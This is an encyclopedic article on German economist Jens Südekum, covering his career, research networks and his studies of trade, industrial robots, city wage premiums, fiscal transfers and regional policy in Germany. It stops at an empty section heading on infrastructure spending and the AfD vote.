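# Jens Südekum: academic career, research and policy advice

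## Education, academic posts and affiliations

Jens Südekum (also spelled Suedekum, born 1975) is a German economist and Professor of International Economics at the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE), the economics institute of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf (HHU). He became known for studies, most of them written with Wolfgang Dauth and Sebastian Findeisen, of how foreign trade and industrial robots changed jobs in Germany. He is also a policy adviser, and since 2025 he has held an honorary post as Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil's personal representative for macroeconomic development. *Ökonom wirft AfD-Führung wirtschaftspolitisches Theaterspiel vor* (2026), a news item from November 2026, still describes him as Klingbeil's adviser.

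### Göttingen and Los Angeles

Südekum, who comes from Goslar in Lower Saxony, began studying economics at the University of Göttingen in October 1996. He spent the academic year 1998–99 at the University of California, Los Angeles, and received his diploma from Göttingen with highest honours in October 2000. He also won the Gustav Hopf Award for the best diploma in the department. These dates, and most of those below, come from a January 2018 CV on the website of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

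He stayed on for his doctorate as a research assistant to Peter Rühmann, who worked on unemployment and encouraged him to study its regional aspects. The university accepted the thesis on 2 July 2003 and graded it summa cum laude. Peter Lang published it as a book the same year.

### The dissertation

Around 2000, some regions of Germany, Italy and Spain had unemployment rates below 5 per cent, while others in the same countries had rates well above 20 per cent. In *Agglomeration and Regional Unemployment Disparities*, Südekum set out to explain how such gaps open and why they last. Economists mostly traced unemployment to national causes such as labour law, benefit rules or a shock to one country, but regions of the same country share most of these. The low-unemployment regions also formed a belt across borders, from southern England through the Benelux countries and western Germany to northern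 Italy, where Europe's production and income were clustered.

Any such comparison depends on where the regional boundaries are drawn. In his thesis, Südekum used 211 mid-sized administrative regions of the European Union, which then had fifteen members, mainly because the data came in that form. Smaller districts would have given him more observations, but people who live in the suburbs and work in the city would have inflated the city's output per employee. Researchers in this field usually address this problem by using local labour markets, regions within which most people both live and work, and many of his later studies compare such regions.

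The other idea he adopted is agglomeration, the clustering of firms and workers in the same places. The arguments for its benefits go back to Alfred Marshall in 1890. Firms in a cluster find specialised workers and suppliers more easily, pick up knowledge from their neighbours, and save transport costs by being near their customers. Scarce housing, congestion and customers who will not move discourage clustering.

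Paul Krugman had built this into a formal theory in 1991, the "new economic geography", in which two regions that start out identical can become a rich core and a poor periphery. But the standard models assumed full employment, so they could not explain regional differences in unemployment. In a second literature, David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald had found that a doubling of a region's unemployment rate is associated with wages roughly ten per cent lower, a pattern they named the wage curve. Their theory included unemployment but took the economic differences between regions as given.

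Südekum's central model joins the two, starting from earlier work by Steven Matusz. Firms assemble a final good from many different intermediate goods, and assembly gets cheaper as the number of varieties grows. Each variety has a fixed cost in labour, so the number a region can produce, N, depends on how many people work there. Competition passes the savings on to workers. In a single closed region the wage that firms can afford is

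w = (θ/β) · N^((1−θ)/θ)

where β is the labour it takes to make one more unit of a variety, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one variety can stand in for another. Put θ at 0.8, just to have a number. The exponent is then 0.25, and a region with twice the employment pays wages about 19 per cent higher.

The other condition is the wage curve. Employers cannot watch their staff all the time, so they pay enough to make workers fear losing their jobs. They have to pay more where unemployment is low, because a dismissed worker can find another job sooner. If two regions differ only in size and shipping intermediate goods between them is costly, firms in the larger region save on transport, can afford higher wages and want more workers. That region ends up with both higher wages and lower unemployment. Its firms then have to pay a further premium, because their workers have less to fear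 from dismissal. If shipping were free, firms in both regions would draw on the same varieties of intermediate goods, and the gaps in wages and unemployment would disappear.

In Südekum's model, migration widens the gaps between regions. People who leave take varieties with them, so the large region becomes more attractive with every arrival. In the textbook account, by contrast, migration closes the gaps because labour becomes scarce in the poor region and wages there recover. If nothing discouraged moving, everybody in Südekum's model would end up in one place. He avoided that outcome by giving workers different degrees of attachment to their home region, a device he called "ad-hoc". The model therefore explains why clustering reinforces itself, but how far it goes depends on an assumption about how much people dislike moving. Expensive housing would have been a more economic reason for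 clustering to stop, and he discussed it elsewhere in the book but did not build it into this model.

A separate chapter deals with differences between regions of a single country. In it, a national union sets one minimum income for all regions. Firms hire only workers whose output covers that minimum, so fewer of the low-skilled find work in the weaker region. The people who leave that region are mostly young and well educated, and their departure lowers the earning power of those who stay, pushing more of them below the minimum. Südekum thought this fitted West Germany, where decades of migration from north to south had not eliminated the regional differences.

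The book is theoretical. Its models reproduce a pattern in its European figures, but this does not test the models, because other theories might reproduce the pattern too.

Südekum discusses policy only in the last few pages of the book. Markets left alone can widen regional gaps, but he did not conclude that governments should try to narrow them, as the European Union spends heavily to do. In his model total output is higher when workers concentrate, so there might even be a case for subsidising concentration. He also cited work, some of it his own, in which regional aid sets off market reactions that increase the inequality it was meant to reduce. He thought that unions could narrow the gaps by paying more attention to regional productivity. Even when concentration raises national output, people who stay in the small region still earn less and lose their jobs more often. Whether the national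 gain justifies this is a question about values, which he deliberately left out of the book.

### From Konstanz to Düsseldorf

After his doctorate, Südekum was a postdoctoral researcher from August to October 2003 at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) in Nuremberg, the research arm of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. That October he became assistant professor at the University of Konstanz. *Increasing Returns and Spatial Unemployment Disparities*, a discussion paper from his Konstanz years, covers the same subject as his thesis, clustering and regional unemployment. *Papers in Regional Science* published it in 2005. He was also a visiting associate professor at the University of Mainz in the winter of 2006–07.

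In April 2007 the University of Kassel offered Südekum a full professorship, which he declined. That October, aged 32, he took a chair at the University of Duisburg-Essen, in its Mercator School of Management. He held the chair for six and a half years, teaching microeconomics, industrial organisation and trade theory, and won the university's teaching award in 2012. He spent the spring of that year at the London School of Economics, in its centre for spatial economics. His shift from regional economics towards international trade happened mostly in this period, though it may have been a small one, since both fields use the same models of scale and transport costs.

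He has held his present chair since April 2014, a date that the CV and the institute's current profile page, DICE's *Prof. Dr. Jens Südekum*, both give. Seven months after he arrived, the University of Kiel offered him a full professorship, and he declined that too. (German academics treat an offer of a chair as a distinction even when they turn it down, and his CV has Kassel and Kiel under honours.)

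DICE specialises in how firms compete in markets and what regulators should do about it. Südekum works in a neighbouring field, but he was a principal investigator in the institute's graduate school for competition economics, which the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded. The DFG also funded a project on how trade affects individual workers' earnings, job stability and mobility. He led it with Dauth and Findeisen from 2014, and his CV lists 2020 as its end. By January 2018 he had published 48 articles in refereed journals, and his work had more than 2,500 citations on Google Scholar.

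### Research networks

Südekum is also a research fellow of several research networks, which elect or invite economists who work elsewhere. Fellows have a place at the network's workshops and access to a discussion-paper series, in which new results can circulate years before a journal publishes them. The robot study, for instance, came out as a discussion paper in 2017 and in a journal in 2021.

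| Network | What it is | Fellow since |
|---|---|---|
| IZA | Labour economics network, formerly run from Bonn | December 2004 |
| IAB | Research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, Nuremberg | April 2005 |
| CESifo | Munich-based international network in economics | October 2010 |
| CEPR | Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists | July 2015 |

His tie to the IAB probably matters most for his research, because the institute holds the records on German workers that many of his studies use. It also led to early collaborations, including five refereed articles published between 2005 and 2014 with Uwe Blien, whose version of the wage curve he had discussed in his thesis. According to the IAB profile *Professor Jens Südekum*, he has sat on the institute's Scientific Advisory Council since 2019 and also sits on the scientific advisory council of the Hans Böckler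 Foundation, which belongs to the German trade union movement.

CESifo has close ties to two other Munich institutions, the ifo Institute and the university's Center for Economic Studies. Clemens Fuest heads all three (IZA, *Clemens Fuest*). Südekum visited CESifo in August 2010, shortly before his fellowship began, and in 2017 he helped organise its summer workshop in Venice on place-based policies (public spending aimed at particular regions).

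Some of the four affiliations are harder to confirm today than others. DICE lists only the CEPR fellowship, and IAB still presents Südekum as a fellow. The best evidence for the CESifo affiliation is an undated profile by Das Progressive Zentrum, a Berlin think tank, that lists all four.

IZA, the institute he joined, no longer operates. The Deutsche Post Foundation set it up in Bonn in 1998 as a centre for labour economics and policy advice, according to IZA's history. On 24 February 2025 the foundation announced that it would stop running research institutes, become a grant-maker for climate and sustainability work, and end IZA's operations on 31 December. In the statement published by IZA (2025), the foundation recognised the value of the institute's network. In a letter of 20 August, IZA (2025) told its members that the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER) would take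 over the network from 1 January 2026, including the discussion papers and the online series *IZA World of Labor*.

The Bonn company is now in liquidation. The network, now called the IZA@LISER Network, has more than 2,000 scholars at over 450 institutions. In July 2026, LISER announced the network's first conference in Luxembourg for that December. Südekum seems to have moved with the network. IZA World of Labor, for which he wrote an article on the economic effects of dialects in 2018, now lists him as affiliated with the University of Düsseldorf and IZA@LISER.

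### Journals, association offices, prizes and rankings

Südekum was an editor of the *Journal of Regional Science* from October 2015 to 2018. He joined the editorial board of the *Journal of Urban Economics* in 2015 and became an associate editor of *Regional Science and Urban Economics* in 2016.

Südekum joined the international economics committee of the German Economic Association (Verein für Socialpolitik) in 2011 and chaired the association's regional economics committee from 2016 to 2020. He joined its extended executive board in 2017. Abroad, he sat on the council of the Urban Economics Association in 2014 and 2015.

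His early research prizes were in regional economics. He won the European Regional Science Association's Epainos Award in 2006 and the BAK Award for regional research, from Basel, in 2007. In 2017 he received the Reinhard and Emmi Heynen Award from his university's society of friends.

The newspaper *Handelsblatt* ranks economists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland by their publications. It placed Südekum third among those under 40 in 2015 and in the top 100 of all ages in 2017. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) ranks economists by influence, which includes citations and attention from politicians and the media. He was among its top 100 in 2017, and DICE reports that he came eleventh in another edition, for which the compilers asked politicians and ministry staff whose advice they valued.

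WIFO's *Gabriel Felbermayr Among the Most Influential Economists in Germany* (2024) reports that Südekum came eighth in a ranking by the research firm Media Tenor in November 2024. An undated DICE notice, *Jens Südekum in the top 10 most influencing economists*, also reports that he came eighth with Media Tenor. It says that scientific relevance makes up 40 per cent of the score and the other 60 per cent comes from media presence (25), political influence (20) and social media (15). According to DICE, he also did well on scientific relevance but stood out in politics and the media.

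## Research on trade, robots and German jobs

In his dissertation, Südekum asked why regions within a country diverge. In his best-known studies, he used data to examine the related question of how a region's jobs change when its industries face new competitors, customers or machines. He did most of this work with Wolfgang Dauth, then at the IAB, and Sebastian Findeisen, then at the University of Mannheim. Nicole Woessner, a colleague at DICE, joined them for the study of robots.

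### Trade with China and Eastern Europe

Germany's yearly imports from China rose from almost nothing in the late 1980s to more than €50 billion in 2008, and its exports to China rose to about €30 billion. Trade with Eastern Europe also grew rapidly after the fall of the Iron Curtain. In the United States, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson had found that regions that competed with Chinese imports lost many manufacturing jobs. In *The rise of the East and the Far East*, Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum (2014) applied a similar method to Germany, but studied exports as closely as imports and included Eastern Europe as well as China.

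Nobody records how many Chinese goods compete with the products of a particular German county, so they estimated this from the county's mix of industries at the start. The rise in import exposure of region i is

Δimport exposure_i = Σ_j (E_ij / E_j) · (ΔIM_j / E_i)

where E_ij is the number of people working in industry j in the region, E_j the number in that industry nationwide, E_i the region's total manufacturing employment, and ΔIM_j the rise in German imports of that industry's goods from the East. A county with 5 per cent of Germany's textile workers gets 5 per cent of the rise in textile imports, divided by the number of its manufacturing workers. The formula for export exposure is the same, with exports in place of imports.

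A correlation between exposure and jobs could mislead. If German toymakers failed through their own mistakes, imports would rise and jobs would disappear, but the imports would not have caused the losses. Dauth and colleagues therefore used only the part of German exposure they could predict from the East's trade with eight other rich countries, including Japan, Canada and Britain. If Chinese toy sales surge in all these countries at once, the reason probably lies in China. Economists call such an outside predictor an instrument. The eight exclude Germany's neighbours and members of the euro, because economic shocks there resemble German ones too closely.

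Trade brought new competitors to regions that made textiles or toys and new customers to regions that made cars or specialised machinery. Every additional €1,000 of imports per worker lowered the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing by 0.19 percentage points, while every additional €1,000 of exports per worker raised it by 0.40 points. Between 1988 and 2008, average exposure rose by €7,060 per worker for exports and €6,147 for imports. Applying the estimates to these increases gives a gain of 2.82 points from exports and a loss of 1.17 points from imports.

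These totals are too large, because some of the growth in trade had other causes. Using a method devised by Autor and his co-authors, Dauth and colleagues attributed only 43 per cent of the export growth and 54 per cent of the import growth to the rise of the East itself. On this more cautious basis, they estimated a net gain of 442,000 full-time jobs, about 69 per cent of them in manufacturing. Manufacturing employment still fell from roughly 16 to 12 per cent of the working-age population, but trade slowed the decline. The American researchers, by contrast, had put the loss from trade with China at more than 1.5 million manufacturing jobs.

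Nearly all of the German gain came from Eastern Europe. Germany already bought much of its clothing abroad in 1988, so Chinese suppliers mostly took business from Greek, Italian and Turkish ones. Eastern European firms competed in goods that Germany itself exported, such as car parts, and this eliminated German jobs. But Eastern Europe also bought German cars and machines, which created more jobs than the imports destroyed. Südekum and his co-authors called their evidence for this explanation suggestive.

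The exact figure of 442,000 is less certain than it looks. In the most demanding version of the manufacturing estimate, the export effect is about 1.9 times its standard error, just below the usual threshold of two. The method also compares regions with one another, so it can show that exporting regions did better than others. Calculating a national total requires assuming that a region without any exposure would have been unaffected.

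Südekum, Dauth and Findeisen also found that West Germany's main winners were in Bavaria and Swabia, and its main losers were the Ruhr area, the Palatinate and Upper Franconia. Gains outweighed losses overall, which they thought might be one reason why protectionism had less appeal in Germany than elsewhere. They urged politicians to take compensation for the losers more seriously.

### What trade did to individual workers

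Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum (2021), in *Adjusting to Globalization in Germany*, used social security records to follow 2.4 million manufacturing workers, one group from 1990 and another from 2000, each for ten years. Unlike regional totals, these records can show whether the people who lost jobs were the same people who found new ones.

Workers who started out in exporting industries earned more over the following decade than workers in industries less exposed to exports. About half of the gain came from higher pay at the same employer and about half from moving to another firm in the same industry. Highly skilled workers made most of these moves. Dauth and colleagues measured skill using wages from an earlier period, which they split into a part that follows the worker from job to job and a part that belongs to the plant. This kept them from counting workers as highly skilled just because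 their plant paid well.

Import competition had only a modest effect on average earnings, but the losses were concentrated. Low-skilled workers suffered most, especially those with many industry-specific skills. So did people at high-wage plants, who lost a premium that other employers did not pay. After a mass layoff, workers from import-competing industries also took longer to recover than those from other industries. In a short companion study of 2017, the three economists had traced part of the regional effect to young people, who took their first job in services when imports hurt local manufacturing. The economists found the same pattern when they studied robots.

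### From national robot counts to local exposure

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Dauth, Findeisen and two colleagues, covers the years 1994 to 2014. In its data, an industrial robot is a machine that runs without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different tasks, such as welding or painting, which excludes lifts and conveyor belts. The number of robots by country and industry comes from the International Federation of Robotics' yearly survey of suppliers. The data on jobs and wages come from IAB records of private-sector employees in 402 counties, which exclude civil servants and the self-employed.

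The robot data have no regional detail, so exposure is again an estimate from the local mix of industries:

Δrobots_r = Σ_j (emp_jr / emp_r) · (Δrobots_j / emp_j)

The first fraction is the share of region r's workers who were in industry j in 1994. The second is the number of robots industry j added nationwide by 2014, per worker it had in 1994. The sum runs over 25 industries.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the national car industry has 100,000 workers and adds 10,000 robots, or 100 per thousand workers. The food industry also has 100,000 workers but adds 500 robots, or 5 per thousand. Regions A and B each have 50,000 workers. In A, 20 per cent build cars and 10 per cent make food. In B, 1 per cent build cars and 20 per cent make food. Everyone else works in services that use no robots.

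- Region A: 0.20 × 100 + 0.10 × 5 = 20.5 additional robots per thousand workers
- Region B: 0.01 × 100 + 0.20 × 5 = 2.0 additional robots per thousand workers

The formula therefore assigns 1,025 robots to A and 100 to B, regardless of how many were actually installed in each, because it treats every car plant in the country as having bought robots at the same rate. In the real data, the average county had a predicted increase of 4.6 robots per thousand workers, and four-fifths of counties were between about 1.0 and 8.5. The most exposed counties were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi build cars.

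Robots and jobs can also rise together for reasons unrelated to automation. If foreigners wanted more German cars, Volkswagen would hire people and buy robots in the same year, and the robots would seem to have created the jobs. Dauth and colleagues therefore used robot installations in the same industries in Spain, Finland, France, Italy, Norway, Sweden and Britain as an instrument, and spread them across German counties according to employment in 1984 (1994 in the East). They then compared counties with similar workforces, broad industry structures, trade exposure and investment in computers.

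### Effects on jobs and wages

The table gives the estimated effect of one additional robot per thousand workers over the twenty years, with standard errors in brackets. The jobs column converts the employment effects into the number of jobs gained or lost per robot.

| | Employment, per cent | Jobs per robot | Average wage, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.47 (0.29) | −1.7 | −0.11 (0.08) |
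| Other sectors | +0.72 (0.46) | +2.0 | +0.09 (0.06) |
| All sectors | +0.07 (0.18) | +0.3 | −0.04 (0.03) |

The head count comes from a separate estimate, in which one more robot per thousand workers lowers manufacturing employment by 0.048 per cent of the population. The data contain 0.28 jobs per inhabitant, or about 3,570 inhabitants for every thousand jobs. One more robot therefore lowers manufacturing employment by 0.048 per cent of 3,570, which is about 1.7 jobs.

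Robots changed which industries people worked in but left total employment about the same. Most of the new jobs were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security, which local firms buy from outside contractors. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained almost no jobs.

Both sector estimates are only about 1.6 times their standard errors. The standard errors in the table allow for the tendency of counties with similar industries to do well or badly together. Both estimates are statistically significant at the usual level with conventional standard errors, which treat counties in different parts of the country as independent. Dauth and colleagues reported both sets of errors and described the effects as significant. Under the stricter errors, the loss in manufacturing and the gain in services are likely but not certain. The evidence that robots caused no large fall in total employment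 is stronger.

People who already worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to stay at their plant if their industry was more exposed to robots. Over twenty years, a worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot exposure spent 171 more days with the original employer than one at the 25th percentile. At the regional level, about three-quarters of the increase in retention came from people who moved to a different occupation at the same plant, on average one with better pay and less routine work. Those who left found it harder to get another manufacturing job.

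Young people who started in services instead of manufacturing accounted for more than half of the decline in manufacturing employment. In exposed regions, more workers aged 30 or under had a degree and fewer had an apprenticeship. It is therefore unclear whether these young people lost out, and Südekum and his co-authors thought robots might even have left them better off in the long run.

Average wages in a region can mislead because they change when low-paid people lose their jobs, so the four economists also followed 720,562 individual manufacturing workers. Workers at the higher of the same two percentiles of exposure earned about €3,357 less over the twenty years than those at the lower one, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. The effects varied widely among workers. People who stayed at their plant gained, while those who had to leave generally lost. Machine operators, whose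 tasks robots take over most directly, lost a total of about 41 per cent of one year's pay over the two decades.

The published results on wages differ from those of an earlier version that also attracted attention. That working paper, *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017), concluded that incumbent workers had gained job security in exchange for lower wages, and suggested that unions and works councils had accepted this trade. It also concluded that robots raised productivity but not wages, and so reduced labour's share of income. In the final 2021 article, workers who stay earn more, and the conclusion about labour's share is gone. The estimated loss per robot fell from two manufacturing jobs to 1.7. The working paper also attributed the whole manufacturing decline to fewer new jobs for young people, and estimated that 275,000 manufacturing jobs had been lost, a figure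 that does not appear in the final article.

### The comparison with the United States

The design came from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's work on the United States. Their paper *Robots and Jobs* (2020) estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. For the same increase, the German estimates are a rise of 0.01 points in employment and a fall of 0.04 per cent in wages, neither distinguishable from zero. The German employment ratio, unlike the American one, leaves out civil servants and the self-employed, but adding them does not change the result.

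German manufacturing also lost jobs to robots, at roughly half the American rate according to estimates by Dauth and colleagues. Germany gained jobs in services, but the American data show no comparable gain.

Labour institutions may explain part of the difference. In regions where union membership was above the median, the effect of robots on keeping workers at their plant was twice as large as in other regions, and the loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. But these estimates are imprecise, and strongly unionised regions may differ in other ways. Another possible reason, raised in the working paper, is that Germany also builds robots, so some of the jobs that automation creates are in German factories.

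### Objections to the research design

The design cannot show what happened inside a factory that bought a robot. A worker who stayed at the same plant may never have worked near one, so the claim that firms moved people from automated tasks to new ones is inferred from industry averages. Studies of individual firms avoid this problem, and some reach more positive conclusions. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, using French firm data and research from several other countries, concluded that automation raises demand for labour in the firms that adopt it and in their industry as a whole. But firms that buy robots are often growing already, and they can take business from rivals that don't buy them. A regional comparison includes at least the local rivals.

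A second difficulty is that manufacturing employment in West Germany was already growing faster in the decade before 1994 in the counties that would later get more robots. If that trend had continued, it would have hidden some of the job losses from robots. When Dauth and colleagues controlled for earlier growth, the estimated loss in manufacturing hardly changed, while the estimated gain in other sectors fell from 0.72 to 0.54 per cent.

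The instrument is also open to question. In the trade study, the three economists excluded euro members and neighbouring countries because shocks there were too similar to German ones. But their seven comparison countries for robots include France, Italy, Spain and Finland, all in the euro. A boom in European car demand could therefore raise robot purchases in both Germany and the comparison countries. In the instrument's defence, the estimates are nearly the same without it, and a statistical test found no conflict between the seven countries' data, though the test could easily miss a flaw they all share.

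The car industry is the strongest reason to doubt how widely the result applies. Südekum and his co-authors compared robots in car making with all other robots. Both kinds reduced manufacturing employment at about the same rate, but the employment gain in other sectors was 0.71 per cent for car robots and only 0.07 per cent for the rest. They suggested that productivity rose especially fast in car making and that exports gave the industry a large market. If so, the job gains outside manufacturing depend on a car industry of a size that few countries have.

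Counties are also small, and many people commute across their borders, a problem Südekum knew from his thesis. When the analysis uses 141 larger commuting zones instead of 402 counties, the estimated losses and gains have the same direction but are less precise. The four economists acknowledged that, as in the trade study, comparing regions reveals little about effects that reach all of them at once.

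### Digitalisation, policy and AI

In August 2018, when the robot study was still a working paper, Südekum set out his own policy conclusions in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, a paper for IZA. He argued that digitalisation would not cause mass unemployment but could increase inequality, with real wages stagnating or falling in the middle of the wage scale.

Südekum began with a much-quoted estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 per cent of workers in the United States were in occupations at high risk of automation. He pointed out that such figures describe what machines could do, whereas firms decide what to automate by comparing costs. Frey and Osborne gave cooks a 96 per cent potential for automation, and cooking robots existed, but people still cooked the food in almost every restaurant.

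His main argument was that automation lowers costs, competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers, and if sales then rise enough, firms need as many workers as before. His example was Amazon, which increased its warehouse robots from 1,400 in 2014 to 45,000 in 2017 and tripled its staff. This is weak evidence for the economy as a whole, because some of Amazon's growth came at the expense of other shops. The argument fails if people already have most of what they want and no longer buy more when prices fall, but Südekum knew of no evidence that this had happened. He added that Germany's workforce would shrink from about 45 million to under 40 million by 2060, so a labour shortage was at least as plausible as a shortage of jobs.

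From this he concluded that redistribution through taxes and benefits would not be enough in the long run. He rejected an unconditional basic income, partly because its supporters wrongly assumed that the end of work was near, and he called robot taxes the wrong approach. He wanted policy to influence what people earn before taxes and benefits, through wages that keep up with productivity, heavy investment in the spread of knowledge, and better education and training. Because he saw ownership of the robots as the central question of digitalisation, he also proposed that governments consider ways for employees to own a share of their firms.

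Südekum wrote that robots had so far hurt wages only slightly, but that the damage could become worse as artificial intelligence and other digital technologies advanced. He was blunter about unemployment. In November 2018 he told the philosopher Richard David Precht in the FAZ, "Please never again say that digitalisation creates mass unemployment". The following May he put the line on a slide in *Digitalisierung und Arbeitsmärkte im Wettbewerb der Systeme* (2019), his presentation for the electrical industry's annual congress. In the 2021 robot article, he and his co-authors were more cautious about the next generation of AI. They wrote that its effect on workers would also depend on how countries design their labour market institutions, and they called for more research. He made all of these statements before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

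## Research on cities, firms and regional policy

In the studies of trade and robots, Südekum compared regions to measure the effect of a shock. Much of his other research is about the regions themselves: why wages are higher in large cities, whether too many people live in them, and what governments should do for places that fall behind.

### Why large cities pay more

In 2014 the average wage in Munich was 43 per cent higher than in Uelzen, a small town in northern Germany, even after allowing for differences in education and demographics. Able people tend to move to large cities, but this explains only part of such gaps. Economists have long suspected that large cities also help workers and employers find better matches. Südekum, Dauth, Findeisen and Enrico Moretti of the University of California, Berkeley, tested this idea in *Matching in Cities* (2022), using IAB records of some 29 million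 private-sector workers from 1985 to 2014. Their main analysis covers men in full-time work in 204 West German local labour markets.

They split each wage into a worker's part and a plant's part, as in the study of trade and individual workers:

ln w_it = a_i + ψ_J(i,t) + x_it·b + e_it

Here a_i is the part due to worker i, ψ_J is the part due to plant J, x_it·b captures age and the calendar year, and e_it is the remainder. The four economists then calculated the correlation between a and ψ within each city. A high correlation means that people who would earn well anywhere tend to work at plants that pay everyone well.

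The correlation was 0.356 in Munich, which has 2.5 million residents in this definition, 0.138 in mid-sized Balingen and −0.062 in Cochem, which has 65,000 residents. Across all 204 cities, a doubling of the population was associated with a 0.061 higher correlation. The likely reason is that larger cities offer more choice. In an average year, the data contain 106 matches between chemical engineers and plants in Munich but only two in Balingen, so a good plant in Balingen may have to hire whoever is available.

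The correlation between a and ψ could look lower in small cities for a purely statistical reason. Where few people change jobs, the estimates of a and ψ are noisy, and the noise pushes their correlation down. When Dauth and colleagues used a method that removes this bias, the correlations rose, but their relationship with city size hardly changed. The evidence that this relationship has strengthened since the 1980s is weaker, because some of their checks suggest that it stayed about the same.

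Südekum and his co-authors called the matching of workers to plants a key factor in the growth of wage gaps between cities, though in their simulations it plays only a modest role in the size of those gaps. If every city matched workers and plants as well as the median city does, the gap in average wages between cities near the top and near the bottom would shrink by 4.6 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if workers were spread randomly across cities.

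Better matching within cities between 1985 and 2014 also raised German labour earnings by an estimated €31 billion, or 2.1 per cent, according to the working paper by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018). A policy that draws people away from large cities could therefore narrow regional gaps but lower national income.

### Inefficient markets and superstar firms

In his most prominent theoretical work, Südekum studies how far a market economy falls short of the best possible outcome. In monopolistic competition, each firm sells a product slightly different from its rivals' and so has some power over its price. Theorists knew that such markets generally use resources inefficiently, but not how large the loss was. *Quantifying the Gap Between Equilibrium and Optimum under Monopolistic Competition* (2020), written with Behrens, Mion and Yasusada Murata, presents a model with many industries,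 in which firms decide whether to enter, weak firms drop out and markups over cost can vary.

Using French and British data, they put the loss at about 6 to 10 per cent of GDP. Some of it arises between industries, because some have too many firms and workers and others too few. The rest arises within industries, where the wrong set of firms survives and firms produce the wrong amounts. An earlier version, *Distorted Monopolistic Competition* (Behrens, Mion and colleagues, 2016), expressed the loss in terms of labour and put it at 6 to 8 per cent. Both figures measure the distance to an ideal allocation inside a model. A government would need to know costs and demand in every industry to reach that allocation, so no actual policy could recover the full amount.

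*Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms*, which Südekum wrote with Joel Stiebale and Nicole Woessner, links automation to the rise of superstar firms, the few companies that pull far ahead of the rest of their industry. The main robot study compared regions, so it could not address this link. Südekum and Woessner first published a paper under this title in a European Commission series in 2019. The version with Stiebale appeared in the *International Journal of Industrial Organization* in 2024, according to Südekum's entry in RePEc, a database of economics publications.

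### What it costs to move money between regions

Germany redistributes tax revenue from rich areas to poor ones so that poor areas can offer better public services than they could afford alone. Henkel, Seidel and Suedekum (2021) estimated the national effects of these transfers in *Fiscal Transfers in the Spatial Economy*. There are no official figures for each area's net payments or receipts, so they compared the taxes raised in 141 labour market regions in 2010 with the public money available there. They put the total redistributed between regions at €53.5 billion a year, or 10.2 per cent of all tax revenue. Frankfurt paid the most, at 13.3 per cent of its GDP, while some poor and remote regions received up to 23.1 per cent of theirs.

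In their model, regions differ in productivity, trade between them is costly, and people move to wherever they are best off. The three economists used it to simulate abolishing all transfers. *The spatial and economic impact of fiscal equalization in Germany* (2021), a summary of the study, reports that 2.8 million people would move to another region and parts of eastern Germany would lose almost a quarter of their population. Because most of the movers would go to more productive places, output per worker would rise by 3.4 per cent and GDP per head by 2 per cent.

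However, welfare would fall by 0.07 per cent. People who move to Munich consider their own rent and commute, but not the crowding they impose on existing residents. Large cities can therefore grow too big, and transfers counteract this by keeping some people elsewhere.

A welfare effect of 0.07 per cent is practically zero, and its sign is not robust. In a preliminary draft, *Fiscal equalization in the spatial economy*, Henkel, Seidel and Südekum (2017) had found that abolishing the transfers would raise welfare by 0.33 per cent and GDP per head by 5.8 per cent. Abolition also raises welfare under some of the alternative settings in the published study, though always by much less than it raises output. The results therefore support the claim that redistribution lowers Germany's output but reduces welfare little or not at all, but they are too sensitive to these settings to show that it makes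 the country better off. Henkel and colleagues also calculated that the best possible scheme would have somewhat smaller transfers than Germany's and raise welfare by a further 0.06 per cent.

### The case for place-based policy

Fiscal equalisation gives poor regions general revenue, while place-based policy subsidises specific investments in particular regions, such as factories, broadband or industrial parks. The standard objection to both is that the money keeps people in weak regions when they would produce and earn more elsewhere. Edward Glaeser and Joshua Gottlieb argued in 2008 that such spending raises welfare only under specific conditions, and that governments face a trade-off between helping poor regions and economic efficiency.

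Südekum warned in his dissertation that regional aid could backfire, and in 2002 he wrote a paper on education subsidies in poor regions with the subtitle "Another Pitfall of Regional Policies?". He later advocated regional policies in *Place-based policies – how to do them and why* (2021) and *Proactive regional policy* (2022). He wants these policies to strengthen local employment, keep production in the region and counter growing inequality between places. By "proactive" he means that governments should act before disruption occurs, whereas existing practice directs aid to regions that have already declined.

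He developed this criticism with Daniel Posch of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Germany's main regional aid programme, the GRW, selects regions mostly by present weakness, such as low incomes and underemployment. In 2024 Südekum and Posch argued that it therefore largely misses regions that still look healthy but depend on industries that climate policy will shrink or transform. *Can Regional Policy Stabilize Structural Transformation?* (2026), which they wrote with the political scientists Heddesheimer and Hilbig, reports only a weak correlation, 0.20, between the programme's business grants and an index of the pressure on regions to transform. The index identifies counties whose industries failed to cut their emissions relative to output between 2000 and 2019. The government is now redrawing the map of eligible regions, and Südekum and Posch want it to include a measure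 of this kind.

Südekum's work contains two answers to the objection. One, from the transfers study, is that keeping people out of overcrowded cities has a value that GDP does not record. But the study estimated that the transfers lower output per head by about 2 per cent, and it dealt with general revenue, not investment grants. A grant that makes a region more productive should reduce national output by less, while one that merely persuades people to stay may reduce it by just as much. For the second answer, Heddesheimer and colleagues cite research in which regional programmes raised local employment and productivity, but they acknowledge that the gains are limited when the money does not address a clear obstacle to development.

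His other answer is that voters in declining regions turn to populist parties, which can delay economic change or make it more abrupt, and so also reduce growth. The models in the transfers study leave out this effect. If regional spending prevents some of it, the efficiency argument against such spending is incomplete.

### Infrastructure spending and the AfD vote

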